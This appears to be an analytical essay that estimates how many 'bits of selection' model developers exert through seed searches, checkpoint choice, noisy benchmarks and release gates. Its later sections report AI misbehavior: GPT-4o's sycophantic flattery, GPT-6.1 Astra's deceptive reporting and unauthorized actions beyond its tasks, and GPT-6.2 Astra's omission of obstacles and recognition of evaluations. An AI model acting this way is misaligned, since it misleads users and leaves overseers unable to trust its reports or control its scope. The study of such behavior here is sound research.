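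The bits of selection in such a formula are hard to count because the result is five fitted constants rather than a winning run. An alternative is to count the distinct settings the procedure could have recommended. If the formula picks one cell of an eight-by-eight grid, it exerts at most 6 bits of selection, whether the fit used 64 runs or thousands. Some of those bits have very little effect on the loss, which Li and colleagues found to be nearly flat around the best settings.

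Tuning a setting on small models applies selection to that setting but not to the large model's random outcome. Suppose a team picks its learning rate from a search over 64 small models, then trains one large model and ships it. The search applied up to 6 bits of selection to the learning rate. The large model's initial weights and data order had none, because there was no second large model to compare it with. If the run produces an odd habit that depends on the seed, no choice has favored or removed that habit.

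The same distinction applies when the team retrains a winner at the same size. Google advises judging each run by the best validation score it reached at any point in training. With 64 runs scored at ten points each, the team is comparing 640 checkpoints, a log-count of 9.3 bits. All 9.3 bits count if the team ships the winning checkpoint. If it keeps only the winning settings and trains a new model, only the 6 bits from choosing among 64 runs remain. Google warns that scores can jump up and down late in training, so the new model may not reach its best score at the same step as the old one.

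### Averaging checkpoints

Google lists Polyak averaging, which averages the weights from many steps of a run, as one remedy for this problem. A team that averages the last eight checkpoints doesn't choose among them, so it adds no bits of selection. Picking the best of the eight would add up to 3 bits. Averaging may well produce a better model than picking would, but any improvement comes from combining the weights.

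Merging models from different runs also adds no bits of selection. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the developers trained two versions at one stage with different learning rates and then merged them. Keeping only the better version would have added up to 1 bit. If they had scored the two versions and the merged model and kept the best, that choice among three candidates would have added up to 1.6 bits.

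### How many runs developers report

Few developers publish the number of runs behind a model, and most of the available figures come from studies of energy use. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) gave an early figure in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They went through the logs of a sentence-analysis system that Strubell and others had published the year before, and found that the project had taken 172 days and 4,789 training jobs.

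Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, report 813 development runs for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. The developers used these runs to make training more stable, compare weight initializations, and choose hyperparameters and data mixtures. *Predictable Scale* trained more models, about 3,700, but its purpose was to find a general rule rather than build a product.

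| Project | Runs | Log-count if all competed in one choice (bits) | How the runs were divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-analysis system (Strubell and colleagues) | 4,789 | 12.2 | 123 small grid searches |
| Learning-rate and batch-size rule (Li and colleagues) | about 3,700 | 11.9 | Separate grids for different model and data sizes |
| OLMo (Morrison and colleagues) | 813 | 9.7 | Five groups by model size and type, including 375 runs at 7 billion parameters |

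Thousands of runs give only about 12 bits if they all compete in one choice, but none of these projects worked that way. The 4,789 jobs formed 123 grid searches, with an average of 39 jobs each. One search of that size gives up to 5.3 bits. If every search had built on the winner of the one before, the total could have reached 650 bits. The actual total is presumably far lower, since some jobs crashed after a few minutes and many searches may have led to nothing that the team kept. The job count isn't enough to determine where the total falls between 12 and 650 bits. For adapting the finished system to a new dataset, Strubell and colleagues assume a single search of 24 jobs, which would add at most 4.6 bits.

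For OLMo, the 9.7 bits in the table count runs that were not all alternatives to one another. The 813 runs preceded several released models of different sizes, and a model with 7 billion parameters was not an alternative to one with 13 billion. If all 375 runs at 7 billion parameters had been candidates for one setting, that choice would have amounted to 8.6 bits. Many of them were probably meant to answer different questions, in which case the selection consists of several smaller choices that may add up to more than 8.6 bits.

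Papers about finished models are a poor substitute for logs when counting candidates, because they leave out many of the ones that lost. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trains language models, says that published reports "only show what worked".

### Experiments as a share of computing

More developers report how much computing their experiments used than how many runs they made. For the OLMo models, development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final training runs used 913, so development took about a third of the total. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* reports a smaller share for an older Arabic model, with 10.7 megawatt-hours for research and development and 41.6 for the main training. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's playbook, reports that experiments and debugging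 for the company's SmolLM3 model took over 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training processor), more than half as many as the final run.

For Olmo 3, development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding those used to generate training data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell compare this with about 50% for the earlier models, but that figure is development relative to final training, not to the total. The earlier share of the total was therefore lower than 50%, and the increase is larger than they say. They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

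Commercial developers seem to be in a similar position. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the source of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, also covers two Chinese companies. It uses stock-market filings to estimate that final runs made up about 23% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, with wide uncertainty. Experiments often leave processors idle, so they may account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

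The Olmo 3 figures allow a rough conversion from compute to bits. Dividing a stage's total GPU-hours by the GPU-hours of its final runs gives the number of full-size candidates the stage could have trained.

| Stage of training Olmo 3 | Development share of GPU-hours | Full-size candidates the total would pay for | Log-count (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 68.5% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
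| Further training on selected data | 97.5% | 40 | 5.3 |
| Training on example answers | 92.9% | 14 | 3.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 97.1% | 35 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) | 91.8% | 12 | 3.6 |

If the team had made one choice at each stage and carried the winner forward, the total would be about 20 bits. Treating the whole project as a single choice gives 5.6 full-size candidates and 2.5 bits. Both figures are estimates. There would be more candidates than assumed in the table if the team experimented on smaller models or used shorter runs, and fewer if some runs failed or were only diagnostic. The two totals differ only because the same computing is divided into choices differently, so a record of the choices is more useful for counting bits than a total of GPU-hours.

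## Discounting for noisy scores and similar candidates

The log of the number of candidates overstates how strongly a team has selected for what it wants when scores are noisy, because the top scorer may not be the best model. It also overstates selection when candidates are nearly identical, as neighboring checkpoints of one run often are, because the team has less variety to choose from. A team can estimate the size of both effects, and together they can remove most of the bits.

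### Selecting on a noisy score

A model's true quality on a task is the average score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Real tests are finite, so the measured score is true quality plus luck. Across the candidates, the correlation between measured score and true quality is 1 if the test ranks them perfectly and 0 if their scores differ only by luck.

Suppose a team picks the top scorer of 16 independent runs, score and quality both follow normal distributions, and their correlation is 0.3.

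1. The best of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Only 0.3 of that lead carries over to quality, so the winner's quality is 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean.
3. For a small shift, the KL divergence in nats is about half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Here that is 0.14 nats, or 0.2 bits.

The choice applies up to 2.65 bits of selection to the score but only 0.2 bits to quality. With accurate scores, picking the better of two models would have raised quality slightly more, by 0.56 standard deviations. The winner has higher quality than a fresh run about 65% of the time, compared with 94% when scores are accurate.

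Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A candidate is more likely to win if luck favored it, so the winner's score overstates its quality. If luck is independent of quality, a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality means that quality accounts for only 0.3², or 9%, of the variance in scores. The winner should then keep only about 9% of its lead over the average on a fresh test. In the earlier example of runs that average 70%, the best of 16 scores about 70.9%, but at this correlation the same model should get only about 70.1% on a fresh test.

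The team can't fix this by processing the same scores further, whether it smooths them, converts them to ranks or feeds them to a statistical model. The data-processing inequality implies that a choice based only on the scores can't carry more information about quality than the scores do. At a correlation of 0.3, each score carries about 0.07 bits about its model's quality, so 16 scores carry about 1.1 bits. The choice can therefore exert at most about 1.1 bits of selection on quality. This limit applies in addition to the 4-bit limit from the log-count.

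Using four times as many test questions would raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.53 and the winner's true gain from 0.53 to 0.94 standard deviations. Training four times as many candidates would raise the gain only to 0.70 and would take far more compute.

*Fruit of Preterition* describes natural selection in similar terms, as a noisy channel from the environment to the population. One source of noise is drift, which occurs because each generation is a finite random sample of what selection favored. Another is that selection acts on traits, which depend only partly on genes, while offspring inherit only the genes. Luck on a test resembles the second source, since developers choose a model by its score but keep its weights.

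The essay gives the capacity of such a channel as ½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) nats. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of quality is about a tenth of the variance of luck, so the formula gives the same 0.07 bits per score. A population can accumulate such small amounts over many generations, but a team chooses among its finished models only once.

### How much of the difference between seeds is luck

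The correlation of 0.3 was an assumption, but we can estimate it from repeated training runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He trained 60,000 networks at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy.

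Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The networks that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

To estimate how much the networks really differed, he calculated how far the scores would spread if each network's errors on different images were independent. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences in quality. For tasks with two possible answers, there is a simple approximation:

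variance due to luck ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test questions)

With an error rate of 10% on 1,000 questions, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If a team's reruns spread no more than that, the team has little reason to believe that one is better than another.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize paraphrases, 1,000 times for each size. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. The table gives his estimates in percentage points. The last three columns are calculated from those estimates, assuming normal distributions.

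| Runs | Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation | Rise in score, best of 16 | Rise in quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, picking the best of 16 seeds gives about 0.1 bits of selection for quality. The networks do differ in quality after four passes through the training data, which matters for searches that stop runs early, but Jordan doesn't show that the early leaders stay ahead.

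Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picking the best seed has a log-count of 13.3 bits. In a longer training setup with 500 seeds, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had leveled off, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better. But he scored every seed on the same images, so luck would also have produced a lasting spread, and Jordan's later split test on a similar network supports the luck explanation. Picard also warns that developers who keep adjusting settings that make no difference are unknowingly trying out seeds. Such a sweep still has a log-count, but it selects almost entirely for luck.

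BERT-large is different because its fine-tuning is unstable. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the model across four tasks. The runs combined 25 random initializations of the final layer with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 of each on a larger one. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model.

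That score includes some winner's curse, since Dodge and colleagues chose the best run on the same 277 questions. However, some runs on the small datasets failed outright and did about as well as always giving the most common answer, so avoiding them is real selection. These failures also make the table's figures for BERT-large rough, because a mixture of failed and successful runs doesn't follow a normal distribution.

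In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. Jordan's figures support this for BERT-large. For BERT-base, a team that followed the advice would gain about 0.1 points of quality from 16 runs, but its score would rise by 1.4 points.

The scores of language models that reason before answering also depend on luck. These models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same weights get different scores each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models on mathematics problems, with 20 random seeds each and no retraining. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, which can't exceed 9.1 points on their shortest test, with 30 independent answers. Even so,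 one more correct answer on that test adds 3.3 points. They also retested several small models that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning, and found that the improvements were within the variation of the model those groups had started from.

More recent papers find smaller but still noticeable variation on longer tests. *LongR* (2026) gives three scores for one checkpoint on questions about long documents, ranging from 35.8% to 37.8%. In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the scores from five seeds on 600 math problems span 2.9 points at one setting and 0.5 points at another that uses twice as many model evaluations. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most commercial providers don't let users fix the seed, so users often can't remove this variation that way. A team that scores one checkpoint three times and reports the best result has exerted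 no selection, because it had only one candidate.

Scores also fluctuate during a run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points on a test of science questions. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with large score fluctuations between checkpoints also had large variation between seeds. The fluctuation at the end of a single run is therefore a guide to seed noise, which they consider too compute-intensive to measure on large models.

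Heineman and colleagues also measured how often small models rank pairs of training datasets in the same order as larger models do. Averaging each model's score over its final checkpoints raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tasks. Changing the metric made a bigger difference. On a set of competition mathematics problems, models with 150 million parameters agreed with models of a billion parameters on only 51% of pairs when the score was the share of correct answers, but on 90% when it was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Choosing between two datasets has a log-count of 1 bit. At 51% agreement, almost none of that bit is selection for the dataset that is better at the larger size, while at 90% about 0.53 bits are.

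### Estimating the effective number of candidates

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would allow as much selection as the actual, correlated ones. We can estimate it from *r*, the correlation between two candidates' scores.

Each score can be split into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part is the same for every candidate, so choosing among them can't improve it. The standard deviation of the individual part is √(1 − *r*) times that of the whole score. The expected gain from picking the best is therefore √(1 − *r*) times the gain for independent candidates.

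For 16 candidates with *r* = 0.5, the gain is 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 standard deviations. Just under six independent candidates would give the same gain, so the choice counts as 2.5 bits instead of 4. With *r* = 0.9, the 16 candidates are equivalent to two independent ones, and the choice counts as 1 bit. The formula (1 − *r*) × log₂ *n* approximates the number of bits, but it tends to be too low. It gives 2 bits in the first example and 0.4 in the second.

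For checkpoints, *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between runs rather than within them. Suppose a team has 16 independent runs with eight checkpoints each, and *r* is 0.9. The 128 checkpoints are then equivalent to about 40 independent candidates, or 5.3 bits instead of 7. The eight checkpoints of a single run are equivalent to fewer than two independent candidates.

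The runs by Dodge and colleagues allow a similar estimate for shared seeds. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation was 0.090 among runs with the same initialization and 0.101 among all runs, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between two runs that share an initialization. The correlation is about 0.1 on the other two small datasets. Runs that share an initialization are therefore nearly independent candidates, even though they have one of their two sources of randomness in common.

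Noise can inflate the estimate of the effective number of candidates, because it lowers the correlation between scores and makes candidates look more different than they are. If a team scores one model 16 times, each time on new questions, the scores are uncorrelated and the effective number comes out as 16. The discount for similarity therefore doesn't replace the discount for noise. If the scores of the 128 checkpoints correlate 0.3 with quality, the winner is 0.3 × 2.16 = 0.65 standard deviations better than average. This reduces the 7 bits of the log-count to about 0.3 bits of selection on quality.

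The share of answers on which two models agree is also the wrong value to use for *r*, because models agree on easy questions whether or not their scores vary together. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At a given size, most seeds reached similar accuracy, but agreement between their individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

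The method also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is false when a few runs go badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their 50 runs, both at the largest size, where the training error had suddenly jumped. If two of ten runs fail and the other eight are equally good, selection helps only by avoiding the failures. This amounts to log₂(10/8), or 0.3 bits, compared with a log-count of 3.3 bits.

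### Properties that nobody scored

Candidates with nearly equal scores on the selection criterion may differ widely in other ways. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

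McCoy and colleagues then tested sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Picking the best of these 100 models on the standard test has a log-count of 6.6 bits. If the standard score doesn't correlate with accuracy on the swapped sentences, none of those bits count as selection for that accuracy, and the chosen model could get anywhere from 0% to 66% of the swapped sentences right. A team that chose by accuracy on the swapped sentences instead would ship the model that got 66%.

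Even a weak correlation can matter when the unscored property varies this much. With a correlation of 0.1, picking the best of 100 on the standard test would raise accuracy on the swapped sentences by about 4 points on average, but the standard score by only about 0.6. If the correlation were −0.1, accuracy on the swapped sentences would fall by about 4 points instead. Either way, this is only about 0.05 bits of selection, and the result for any single shipped model is still mostly due to chance.

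Jordan found the same asymmetry in image classifiers. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that their true accuracy on similar photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Among 50 such networks, we would expect at least two to differ by more than a point on sketches. Jordan doesn't know why accuracy varies more when the test images differ from the training images.

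A wide spread on an unscored property can also come from a poor test. Van der Wal and colleagues' models varied a great deal on tests of gender bias, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Jordan's figures for sketches avoid this problem because he had already removed the part of the spread due to luck. A follow-up study described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) gives separate evidence that McCoy's models really differ. It grouped the 100 models by whether training could have moved between them without passing through weights with higher error, and the groups were essentially the same as those found by separating models that use sentence structure from models that rely on shared words.

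Models trained with different seeds can also differ internally. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites an experiment in which 146 internal features passed a strict statistical test. The feature with the largest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. A developer who inspects one run may therefore find a striking feature that would be weaker in another run of the same recipe.

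Evolution has a counterpart to these unscored properties. *Fruit of Preterition* argues that selection can act on only a small fraction of a population's genes at once, so most genetic variation drifts at random.

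## Counting release decisions

Some properties of a model are first tested just before release. If a company then ships one of several finished candidates, the selection is at most the log-count. If it has a single candidate to ship or hold back, the selection is log₂(1/*p*) bits, by the pass-mark formula, where *p* is the share of comparable candidates that would pass. A company may also enter several variants in a public ranking and publish only the best score. The log-count then applies to the variant in the ranking, which isn't always the model that customers receive.

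### Estimating how many candidates would pass

The simplest estimate of *p* for a pass-or-fail gate is the fraction of past candidates that passed. If 8 of the last 10 passed, *p* is about 0.8 and the gate exerts 0.32 bits of selection. If every candidate passes, *p* is 1 and the gate exerts no selection, because the company ships the same models it would have shipped without the gate.

Ten passes in a row don't prove that *p* is 1. But if *p* were below 0.74, ten straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time, so the gate probably applies no more than 0.43 bits of selection. For *n* passes without a failure, this limit is log₂(20)/*n*, or about 4.3/*n* bits.

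A gate may also have no failures because engineers ran the same tests during development and dropped the candidates that did badly. In that case, the selection happened in those earlier choices.

The count should cover attempts rather than projects, because a team that fixes and resubmits a model until it passes will get every project through, however strict the gate is. Public records also make *p* look too high, since companies announce releases but rarely mention the candidates they held back. When a company tightens its tests, earlier passes become a poor guide to how often models will pass the new gate. If the company has kept its old candidates, it can run them through the current tests and count how many pass.

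Errors in a gate reduce the selection on the property it is meant to test. Suppose a third of candidates mislead users about their work, and the gate stops 80% of those but also 10% of the honest ones. Two thirds of all candidates pass, which is 0.58 bits of selection on the test. The share of misleading models falls from 33% of candidates to 10% of releases, which is only 0.22 bits of selection for honesty.

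### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release.

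| Check before release | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Supported release |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | No failure mentioned | Could have blocked release |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | No result given | Mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block releases |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
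| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Decided the release |

The release process had no test for sycophancy. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. A check contributes to selection only if a bad result can change what ships, so the testers' judgment contributed nothing here. OpenAI based the decision on users' short-term reactions, which it measures by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

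OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback in training, by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy.

In OpenAI's account, engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one updated model and then evaluate that model for launch. Each small change they could have left out is worth up to 1 bit. The launch decision was a pass/fail gate. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 and mentions no rejected ones. Five passes in a row would limit the gate to about 0.86 bits, but a list of releases can't show how many candidates failed.

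Later reporting describes a choice among several versions. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says that a version labeled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it. The Decoder doesn't give the number of versions, so the log-count is unknown.

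The two accounts disagree about the warning, since OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. They agree that user metrics outweighed the testers' doubts, so in both the release favored models that users liked or returned to.

Withdrawing the update was another release decision. OpenAI chose between two finished models, this time based on sycophancy, which adds up to 1 bit of selection. It could only pick the less sycophantic of the two, and The Decoder reports that the March version it went back to also had sycophancy problems. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

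### Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies can test unreleased variants there without revealing who made them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. It found 16 more on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The conference abstract also gives the figure of 27 but refers to Meta only as "one provider".

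Choosing one of 27 variants supplies at most 4.8 bits by log-count, or at most 3.4 bits of KL divergence if the variants were independent draws. Llama 4 was a family of models, and if the variants were nine versions each of three models, each choice would supply at most 3.2 bits by log-count. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the private scores, so they can't show that Meta used them to choose.

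Meta apparently released a different model from the one in the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in early April, and users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the study, the ranked version may have been a slightly different one "optimized for conversationality". If so, selection by Arena score acted on a model that customers didn't get. It would have affected the released model only if both versions came from a recipe that the Arena results had helped to choose.

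Singh and colleagues estimated how much a company gains by testing many variants. They simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and recorded the average best score for up to 50 variants. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures can't describe the same simulation, because with normally distributed scores the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

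They also ran a test on the real site, using models from Cohere, the company where several of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies count as one candidate, so choosing between them involves no selection. Their confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way, so luck easily explains the 17-point gap. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about twice its standard error, assuming 95% intervals, which suggests that at least part of it is real. Publishing the higher of the two scores instead of picking one at random gains 19 points on average, half the gap.

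Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the effect is much smaller. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation's result depends entirely on an arbitrary spread of scores and mixes real differences between variants with luck in the voting. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

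Arena has the better argument about luck, provided that each variant gets thousands of votes. Its figure implies that the best of 27 identical models would gain about 10 points by luck, while the wider intervals in Cohere's test imply about 22. New votes would remove most of either gain. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

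But the real differences between variants matter most when counting selection. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and the luck in each score is as small as Arena's figure implies. The winner's true score is then about 28 points above average, and luck adds only about 3 points to its measured score. New votes will confirm the 28 points. Arena's defense of private testing thus supports the view that choosing among variants can exert real selection, here for answers that Arena's voters prefer.

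Arena also rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that any developer may test as many variants as its systems can handle. It had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this does not address the main complaint, that companies can test dozens of models and hide all but the best. Hiding the other models also prevents outsiders from calculating the log-count. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, which would make the number of candidates public.

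### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without asking.

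In Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. A release gate that tests only whether models stay within scope would favor models that give up early.

The number of bits of selection this gate applies depends on which candidates count as comparable. GPT-6 Astra passed the gate at the beginning of September. It exceeded its authority in 0% of cases in a new test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI (2026) added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol followed at the company's developer conference,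 and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*.

| Candidates treated as comparable | Passed | Estimated selection (bits) | Upper end of 95% interval (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra models up to the rejection | 1 of 2 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Astra models up to November 2026 | 2 of 3 | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| All GPT-6 models up to November 2026 | 6 of 7 | 0.22 | 1.2 |

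The intervals assume that the candidates were independent and that the gate stayed the same, and neither is quite true. The Sol models are cheaper models for everyday work and may pose less of a problem for the gate. Many of OpenAI's known security incidents in 2026 involved internal models, which weren't candidates because the company never planned to release them.

A model may also have to pass other gates before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach the public. The bits from successive gates can be added if each *p* is the share of models reaching that gate that pass it. If nine in ten pass the internal review and two thirds of those pass the public one, the total is 0.152 + 0.585, or about 0.74 bits.

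After rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, find the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The release decision therefore selected against one way of training the base model further, but not against anything in the base model itself. Retraining in response to a failed test has to be counted separately.

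Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The bits of selection from the release gate count toward this model, because it passed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, so a model can evidently pass the gate despite some decline in this area.

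OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes when it is being evaluated. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a release gate can select for recognizing tests as well as for the behavior it is meant to check.

### Why release decisions need their own entries

Suppose a project exerted 20 bits of selection through benchmark scores, roughly the higher estimate for Olmo 3, and then applied a gate for staying within scope that two thirds of candidates pass. The gate adds only 0.58 bits, which barely changes the total. But if the benchmark scores don't correlate with staying within scope, those 0.58 bits are the project's only selection for it. A release decision therefore needs its own entry, which should also note any warning that the developers overruled.

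## Counting when developers redesign the recipe

Suppose a company's support chatbot keeps inventing refund policies. One team trains 20 models from the same recipe with different seeds and ships the one that invents the fewest. Another team trains one model, reads its mistakes, changes the data, the reward or the code, and trains again, until it has also trained 20 models. Counting models gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for both teams.

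For the first team, 4.3 bits is the correct ceiling, because the seeds and the recipe fix the distribution of its models before anyone sees a score. That ceiling doesn't apply to the second team. Its last recipe depends on 19 earlier sets of results and on what the engineers know about training, and the chance that they would have written that recipe on the first day may be one in a billion. In staged selection, the lengths of the lists give a ceiling, but there are no such lists here, so a ceiling has to come from what the engineers learn between rounds.

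### The ceiling from feedback bits

Feedback bits are the information about earlier results that reaches whoever designs the next run. If a designer always responds to the same results in the same way, one pass-or-fail result can lead to at most two recipes, and *k* such results to at most 2ᵏ. After *m* rounds with *k* bits each, at most 2^(*mk*) final recipes are possible. Twenty rounds of ten pass-or-fail results therefore give at most 200 bits.

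The baseline for these 200 bits is the same designer working from made-up results, each decided by a coin flip. The made-up results match the real ones with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the real results can make any final recipe at most 2²⁰⁰ times as likely as made-up ones would. This is the log-count argument applied to results instead of candidates.

The real figure is usually much lower. If each test passes 90% of the time, its result is mostly predictable and carries 0.47 bits, so 200 results carry at most 94 bits. Tests that tend to fail together carry even less. A score reported to a tenth of a percentage point has about a thousand possible values, or almost 10 bits, but many of those bits come from luck. If scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, each carries about 1.2 bits about quality, and 20 scores carry at most 24. A team can also limit feedback by telling the designer only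 whether the new model beat the previous one, in which case 20 rounds give at most 20 bits.

Reading transcripts greatly raises the upper limit on the bit count. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a hundred failed conversations of 3,000 characters each contain about 300,000 bits, and 20 such rounds contain about 6 million.

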